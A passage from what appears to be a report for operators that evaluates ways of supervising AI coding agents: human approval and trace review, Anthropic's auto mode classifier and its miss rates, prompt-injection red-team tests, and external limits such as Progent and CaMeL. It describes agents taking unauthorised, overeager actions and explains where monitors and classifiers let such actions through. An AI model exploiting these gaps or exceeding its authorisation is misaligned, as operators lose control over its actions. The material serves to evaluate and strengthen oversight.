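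### Fatigue and complacency

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often participants caught silent defects after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 when the defect came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, seeing the agent complete one task correctly was enough to cancel the effect of seeing it fail.

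Six tasks are too few to cause the fatigue that fifty prompts might, so a better name for this pattern is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been working well. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied the effects of complacency on performance in 1993. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined the related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have handed over control are slower to understand what has gone wrong.

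The distinction between fatigue and complacency matters to operators because the remedies differ. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but will not cure complacency, which comes from the agent's good record and may get worse as agents improve. Anthropic's experiment cannot separate the two, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had also seen the agent propose a long run of sensible commands.

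Complacency is also sometimes reasonable, and several interviewees deliberately checked low-stakes work less. It was a problem in the experiment because people became less vigilant in response to passing checks, even though they had been told how little those checks covered.

### Following the agent's trace

A trace is an agent's record of its steps, often with explanations and screenshots. It is meant to show the supervisor how the agent reached its result, which neither a single prompt nor a finished product can do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser.

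In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves with its ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed a child's price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. A trace written by the agent can also repeat the mistake the supervisor is looking for. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log.

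The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants looked at a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A citation display gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

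| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake because it shows a sensible plan but hides the step where the agent carried it out badly. The specification display directs attention to the result instead, but participants took over two minutes longer per answer with it. The ranking of the displays is tentative because each came with its own three questions, and some questions may have been easier.

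For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

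The published averages imply that those two judgements came from fewer false alarms. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but they rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. The new display also saved time, but the miss rate stayed at 46%.

People did not find more errors with the new interface, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence in those cases was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. With so few people, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Still, higher confidence without more errors found is a problem for an operator who uses confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

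Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the displays by hand to imitate an automatic system and based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it. An independent check of each requirement might work better, but their study didn't test one.

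Almost four minutes per error would still be fast enough for a ten-minute hold in the outbox, provided the supervisor starts reading at once.

### Trained staff and real stakes

The miss rates in these experiments do not show which form of supervision is best, because the tasks and errors differed too much. But the experiments suggest that each form needs a different remedy. Someone approving single actions needs to see each action's consequence and the user's original instruction, and needs to receive few enough requests to read them. A reviewer of finished work has enough information but must think of a test that the work could fail. A person following a trace may benefit most from evidence that does not come from the agent.

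None of the experiments tested trained employees who know the system, are accountable for any damage and have time set aside to supervise. A cautious operator would choose such people, and there is some reason to expect them to do better than the participants did. In the coding study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so training in the task may matter more than familiarity with the tool. One participant also said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been high.

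But that employee would also work under conditions that the experiments didn't test. She might supervise the same reliable agent for months and see a dangerous action once or twice a year, whereas every participant saw at least one within a session. Her knowledge and responsibility would make her more watchful, but the long run of good results would make her less so, and these studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

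The experiments also provide little evidence about watching an agent live. In the approval experiments the agent waited for an answer, and in most of the review experiments it had already finished. Nobody measured how long a person who watches an agent among other duties takes to notice a problem.

An operator could answer part of the question by testing its own staff on their own systems with Anthropic's method, which changes the text of one prompt and never runs the dangerous command. The method could also supply the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The operator would need to repeat the test over months, at unpredictable times, and count both the dangerous requests that staff approve and the harmless ones they refuse.

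## Tests of the guardrails that vendors supply

The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers is part of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code runs without routine approval prompts. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, so many operators now rely on it without having chosen it. Anthropic and outside researchers have published miss rates for auto mode ranging from 5.7% to 81%. Much of that variation comes from how auto mode makes decisions.

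### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer tells the agent to "cancel my job" on a computing cluster that she shares with colleagues. The agent starts by reading files and searching for the job's name. Anthropic's auto mode lets these steps run unchecked because they use tools on a fixed list of those that cannot change anything. The developer can also add her own rules to forbid an action, require a prompt or allow an action, and these apply before the classifier runs. However, auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic admits that its list of such broad rules will never be complete.

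Edits to files inside the project directory also run without a check. Anthropic's reasons are that checking each one would slow routine work and that developers can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of their code.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents (agents that take over part of a task). The command that cancels the job is one of these actions. In the first of two stages, a model answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the first stage flags the command, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

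In its reasoning, the classifier checks the command against a list of block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, if the agent picked the job whose name looked closest, the classifier should block the command because the job might belong to a colleague.

At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic also left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The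 chosen design has a drawback in the developer's case, because the list of who owns which job is a tool result and the classifier never receives it.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode goes back to prompting the developer for approval.

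A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. The text still reaches the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to redirect the agent despite the detector and then get it to propose an action that the classifier accepts. The classifier does not receive the planted text.

Subagents need extra checks because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if a user had written it. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts and the work when the subagent finishes. It can refuse the assignment, but if it finds a problem in the work, it only attaches a warning to the results.

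According to the documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks them when the user's instructions call for it. The operator therefore loses some of the checks those questions provide, as well as the permission prompts.

### Anthropic's results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

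| Test set | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage exists to remove false alarms. If an operator's agents took 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms a day, and both stages together would raise about 40. However, with the second stage added, the classifier would miss roughly one more dangerous action a day. Most operators would probably accept that for code that is well backed up, but some should not accept it for a payment system.

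The second stage handles only the actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first missed. All of the rise from 6.6% to 17% must therefore come from actions that the first stage flagged and the second released, which make up about 60% of the missed overeager actions.

The 17% is only nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The operator with 10 dangerous actions a day could therefore expect between about one and three misses a day.

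The interval allows for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which are the ones where a guardrail matters most. If those are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should receive, which may have made the miss rate look slightly lower. Even so, it called the 17% "the honest number" and published it alongside the much better figure for synthetic leaks.

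The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's own staff. By default, the classifier treats most systems outside the project as external, and according to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that it lacks information about the operator's infrastructure. A company with many internal servers may therefore see a higher rate until somebody adds those servers to the settings.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

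Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of code changes waiting for review. The agent then proposes a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user mentioned the pull request but did not ask for anything to be overwritten. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as permission for later actions.

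This fits the pattern in the two stages. A quick check, instructed to block when in doubt, stops the force push. A longer check then searches for a reason to allow it and finds a sentence that resembles consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A person reading the same prompt could make the same mistake, as volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did when they approved requests that broke a restriction. But she knows what she meant by "clean up" if she stops to think, whereas the classifier can use only her words.

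### A test built from ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it might cover and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. For example, in one prompt the user named the exact job to cancel, while in a vaguer one the user only remarked that a stale job "could use attention".

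For each prompt, a fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and system to determine which items the user had authorised. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to leave other items with very similar names untouched. It worked in an isolated environment with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False-alarm rate |
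|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that did not | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The 95% interval around the 81.0% is 73.8% to 87.4%. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode exempts by design. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is sound for source code but weaker when a project file controls a live system, because damage may happen before anyone looks at the version history.

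The exemption explains only part of the result. The classifier still passed seven in ten of the unauthorised actions that reached it. The task of clearing stored files also raises the overall miss rate substantially, since 78 of its 84 unauthorised actions got through. Without that task, the miss rate is 37 of 58, or 64%.

Anthropic's stated policy covers job cancellation, and the company gives "cancel my job" as an example of a request that does not authorise the agent to pick a job by its name. The classifier still let through 15 of the 30 unauthorised cancellations that reached it.

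Caution on live systems reduced misses a little but greatly increased false alarms. The miss rate fell from 88.1% for the low-risk systems to 74.7% for the high-risk ones, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed safely. It completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks, and nearly all of the gain came from restarting services.

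Some of these numbers depend on debatable definitions. Under Ji and colleagues' rule, the remark that a job "could use attention" counts as permission to cancel it. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat a sentence like "can we fix this?" as a question rather than a request, so Anthropic might defend a few of the 22 blocks counted as false alarms. A language model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with its labels on 44. The agent ran each prompt only once. It may also have edited files more often with the simulated tools than it would on a real system.

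### Why 17% and 81% answer different questions

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of dangerous actions. Anthropic measured how often the classifier would let through the overeager actions noticed in its employees' sessions. Ji and colleagues measured how often auto mode lets an agent cross a boundary when permitted and forbidden targets are close neighbours. They say their result does not contradict Anthropic's and should not be taken as an estimate for ordinary use.

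An operator's own rate depends on the mixture. If a quarter of its dangerous actions resemble Ji and colleagues' cases and the rest resemble Anthropic's, then

**miss rate = 0.25 × 81% + 0.75 × 17% = 33%**

At that rate, an operator with 10 dangerous actions a day has 3.3 misses instead of 1.7. The number may be close to 1.7 if the agents mostly write new code, but an operator whose agents clean up shared systems, where many things have similar names and different owners, should expect more.

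The published miss rates also rise as the danger becomes less visible in the command itself. The classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks and, in a later version, 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. It missed 17% of the overeager actions, which are wrong only given what the user asked, and 70% of the ambiguous actions it received, which are often wrong only given facts such as who owns a job. Those facts are usually in the tool results that Anthropic withholds from the classifier. A better model alone would not solve this, because it would still have to guess who owned the job.

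For the same reason, an operator cannot compare two vendors by their published miss rates unless both used the same test cases. A vendor with a worse guardrail will still report a lower miss rate if it tests only obvious dangers and the other vendor includes its hardest cases.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Some of the changes followed a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that also sells monitoring software for agents. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier with other attacks it had not shared.

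After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the withheld and shared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic had already seen the shared ones when it made its changes. If the miss rate on the withheld attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic did not report how many attacks there were or whether the stricter classifier also blocked more harmless actions. It warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% miss rate does not describe real use.

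Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but describes design problems that the pilot revealed. One is when the classifier should step in. Stepping in when the agent writes a risky change causes many needless blocks, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it. Another is how much information to give the classifier. With too little, it cannot judge the case, but more information makes it slower and more expensive and exposes it to planted text.

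Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks what the user would lose and gives the classifier the result. Before the agent publishes code, Claude Code also reports whether the destination is public or private. Because Claude Code gathers these facts itself, the classifier's decision doesn't rely on the agent's explanations. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions for Claude, and by default it now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

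The rules about consent have become stricter. According to the documentation, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite, and it normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, approval in the conversation is not enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The list of actions that the classifier blocks by default has grown from "more than twenty" rules to over 40 entries. Two entries closely match Ji and colleagues' tasks. One covers changes that affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster, and the other covers deleting things that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

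Edits inside the project still skip the classifier, except edits to protected files such as the repository's settings and the agent's own configuration. The 81% describes a version of auto mode that Anthropic has replaced, but most of the exemption behind 51 of the 115 misses remains.

The newer version is more permissive in one respect. In March, auto mode ended an unattended session after three blocks in a row, since nobody was there to answer a prompt. Now the agent carries on, though the blocked action still doesn't run. That is convenient for overnight work, but it gives an agent that keeps trying for the same result more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has blocked an action once is likely to block a similar one again.

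The documentation describes a weakness in long sessions. A user can tell the agent not to publish anything until she has reviewed it, and the classifier will enforce this as long as her message remains in the conversation. But the message may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, and says auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

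### A test with planted instructions

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt-injection test comparing Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex has a similar automatic approver called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

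| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without an approver | Attacks that succeeded with the automatic approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. However, the ten runs of each scenario are not independent tests, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counted by scenario, the result is zero successes in 72, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% at 95% confidence. That limit would fall to 0.4% only if all 720 attempts were independent.

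The result is also weak evidence of how well auto mode works. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded with the permission checks switched off. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode could have stopped at most two more. The effect of the approver is much easier to measure in Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate by about 70%.

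The comparison between the vendors is fair in some ways. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not designed to defeat OpenAI's, and both products used the same browser connection. But this connection left out the protections in each vendor's own browser extension, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Because the attacks targeted an older model, the test also does not show how well auto mode resists an attacker who studies the current version and adapts.

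Willison (2026) reported in late August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode and put its success rate at 80%. That rate applies only to this attack, but a single success outside the 72 scenarios is enough to show that auto mode is not immune. Willison had earlier quoted Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but zero successes in 72 scenarios could not establish that.

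### Approvers compared on the same tasks

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several approvers on the same tasks, so differences between test sets could not affect the comparison. For auto mode, they ran Anthropic's program with its own rules and instructions, but replaced the model inside the classifier with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the agent. Their results are therefore evidence about auto mode's rules and the input its classifier receives, but they do not give the miss rate of the product that Anthropic sells.

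The tests used 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark in which an ordinary development request could lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. They also used 102 new tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a supplied tool that does the job but also damages a file. The command looks harmless because the harmful code is in the tool. Each of these new tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

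The other approvers included CARE, which relies mainly on fixed rules, and three guardrail models that judge text. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, the file system proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. YoloFS lets every command run and then shows the agent what changed. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what the command does, and passes that record to a model, which decides whether to keep the changes.

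| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Auto mode, altered | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
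| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These figures are shares of tasks that ended badly, so they aren't comparable with the miss rates for single actions. On SABER, the altered auto mode did slightly better than the other existing systems, but it prevented only a quarter of the harm that occurred when there was no approver. It also reduced the share of tasks that the agent finished safely from 57.4% to 44.0%. Part of the difference may come from the surrounding program, because the agent without an approver did not run inside Claude Code.

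Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the identical command in 3.9% of their safe twins, so it could not tell the two apart. Even a careful person would need to see more than the command to do so.

Wu and colleagues then varied what a single approver model received on the hidden-harm tasks. When the model saw the whole conversation but no record of effects, it held harm to 17.6% by blocking commands readily, including 61.8% of the safe twins. When it saw a record of what the command had done, harm fell to 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the twins. When it instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it again blocked 61.8% of the twins. On these tasks, only the record of observed effects let the approver limit harm without blocking most of the safe twins.

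YoloFS had much the same information as Caper but left over four times as much hidden harm. It gave the information to the agent after the command had run, which worked well when the agent acted on it. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approver, partly because undoing a change does not recover a password that has already leaked.

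Caper's lead needs some discounting because Wu and colleagues designed the system and built the hidden-harm tasks themselves. They also revised SABER's scoring, although Caper came first under the original scoring too. Their trial inside Claude Code is a fairer test of the idea, because they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept the same agent and approver model. With Caper, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm instead of 14.8%, and only 6.9% of the hidden-harm tasks did, compared with 62.7% under the classifier. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about the rehearsal and prepares for it.

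Rehearsal also works only for effects that stay inside the copy. An agent can delete a table there and the table can be restored, but it cannot send a customer list to an outside firm as a trial. Caper therefore cuts the network connection during the rehearsal and reports any attempted transfer. This is enough to block a leak, but the approver must judge a legitimate transfer without knowing its result.

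The comparison does not include Codex's Auto-review. By default, Codex confines the agent to its workspace and calls the reviewer only when the agent asks to go beyond it, so most of the harm in these tasks would never have come up for review.

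## Tests of limits enforced outside the agent

The workspace that confines Codex is an external limit. An action outside it fails unless somebody grants more access, however reasonable the action looks. Unlike a classifier, which can misjudge any action it receives, a working limit stops every action it covers. It does nothing about other actions, so the operator needs to know what harm the agent can still do inside the limit. The operator also needs to know how much ordinary work the limit prevents.

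### Four limits on the customer database

The database enforces narrow permissions by checking every command against a list of what each account may do. If an agent's account can only read names and addresses and mark duplicates, the database rejects any command to delete a record or read a card number, whatever led the agent to send it. The agent could still mark every customer as a duplicate, because the database doesn't check the reason for a command.

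A list of allowed actions sits between the agent and its tools and can also check the details of each call. For example, it could allow emails only to the company's own addresses and merges only between records with the same postcode. It blocks any call that matches no rule. This stops the agent from emailing the customer list to an outside firm, but not from sending it to the wrong colleague. It also doesn't stop the agent from merging the son's record with his father's, since they share a postcode.

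An isolated environment is a separate machine, or a closed-off part of one, with its own copy of the customer table and few or no connections to other systems. The agent can ruin the copy without changing the live table. However, if it merges the records of a father and son in the copy and an employee imports the result, the error reaches the live table. Anthropic also warns that an isolated agent with any outside network access can leak whatever it can read.

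Rollback restores data from a backup. It does nothing about a leak, but it prevents permanent loss of anything an intact backup holds. It still depends on observation, because somebody has to notice the loss in time and work out what to restore. If the company backs up at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the son's record at 4 p.m., restoring the whole table would also erase fourteen hours of orders. To restore only his record, somebody has to check the log to see which record the agent deleted.

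All four limits allow misuse of access that the operator properly granted. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a design that keeps sensitive data outside the agent and carries out an action only if it exactly matches a request that the operator's policy has approved. The test used AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to redirect an agent that handles email, banking, travel and chat messages. Four of 629 attacks succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the target, and in one, the agent changed the wrong item.

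### What ordinary limits cost coding agents

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work coding agents lose when the operating system enforces common company restrictions. They tested 12 models, each inside an agent program such as Claude Code or Codex, on 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

- At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere.
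- At the ordinary-user level, it lost its administrator rights.
- At the strict level, it could also write only to a few working folders and connect only to a fixed list of domains, and the system closed the remaining routes to higher privileges.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered them as error messages.

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strict level than at the open one. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost per task rose by 21%. An operator who chooses a model by its score in an unrestricted test may therefore choose the wrong one for a restricted system.

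Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible at the strict level because they required something the restrictions forbid. The outcomes on the other 82 show what the limits cost when a permitted solution exists:

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
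| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The file and network restrictions, which would do most to contain a leak or a stray deletion, lowered the score by another 1.8 points. The split might have been different if the researchers had added the restrictions in another order, but it suggests that an operator whose agents already run as ordinary users can add the file and network restrictions with fairly little further loss.

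The losses were also concentrated in tasks whose original solutions broke under the limits. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked at the strict level for 50 of the 82 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the restrictions, and the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, an operator could look for such tasks by running its existing scripts under the planned limits and seeing which ones break.

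About a third of the strict-level runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Agents often kept trying, and runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refused connections. The researchers closely read 200 strict-level runs of two tasks and attributed nearly all the extra cost to agents building substitutes, such as by compiling a tool they could not download. Unlike a classifier, a fixed limit blocks the same action every time, so the repeated attempts mostly cost money.

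Some of the apparent losses came from the tests. On one task, an automatic check failed every strict-level run because it looked for a tool in a folder the agent could no longer write to. When the researchers let the check accept the tool in another folder, 80.6% of the runs passed. A company's software may also need files to be in particular folders, so a limit can break a job even when the agent has done it correctly.

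Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not the harm they prevented. The strict level limited what the agents could change but not which files they could read, so it would suit a company worried about damage better than one worried about confidentiality.

### Rules that follow the task: Progent

If an agent handles many kinds of request, a fixed list of allowed actions that covers them all will allow too much for any one of them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write a new list for each task, based on the user's request and the available tools. If an employee asks the agent to merge duplicate records, for example, the list might allow it to read and merge records but not to send email. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that the list doesn't allow.

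As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once. Changes that widen it need a person's approval, unless the operator has set the system to accept or refuse them automatically. Planted text might fool the model into proposing a rule that allows outside email, but the rule can't take effect without approval. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo test widened access, so a person would have had few requests to review.

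On the AgentDojo test, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o. Progent cut that to 1.0%, even though the researchers set the system to accept every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On a second standard test, the Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

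Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the access the task requires, such as planted text that persuades a shopping agent to favour one seller's product. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it can't stop the agent from giving the user a misleading answer.

### A plan made before reading the data: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "fetch the records, compare them, merge the matching pairs". A separate model reads the records but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The operator can add policies that use these labels, for example to stop customer data from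 reaching anyone not allowed to see it.

An instruction hidden in a customer's notes field can't add an email-sending step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. But the instruction can still corrupt a value. If it leads the reading model to identify two customers as the same person, the program will merge them. CaMeL would also merge the father and the son, because that mistake can happen without an attack.

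Accounts of how much useful work CaMeL costs differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance on AgentDojo comparable to that of an undefended agent, while Davidovich and colleagues summarise the original result as a drop of several points with a 2.8-fold token overhead. Ma and Schmid found a much larger loss when they ran the released versions of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo:

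| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 297 | 68 |
| Progent | 24 | 337 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 356 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. With Progent, the agent completed nine fewer of the 68 ordinary tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed more of the users' tasks than the undefended agent, probably because it could carry on after an attack was blocked. Ma and Schmid designed SecureClaw and had to adapt the two rival systems to the test, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well both perform.

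How much CaMeL reduces performance also depends on the model, which has to plan for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered halfway through that it needed a step its program did not include.

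On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as if it were an instruction. An extension that keeps text and instructions separate between agents stopped those attacks too, but lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

The case for using CaMeL today is weaker than those averages suggest. Without it, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. CaMeL therefore prevented harm mostly in older, weaker models, while the strong ones still completed noticeably less useful work with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL's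 protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Whether that is worth a 13-point loss in useful work depends on how much a single successful attack would harm the operator.

### Isolation and the number of prompts

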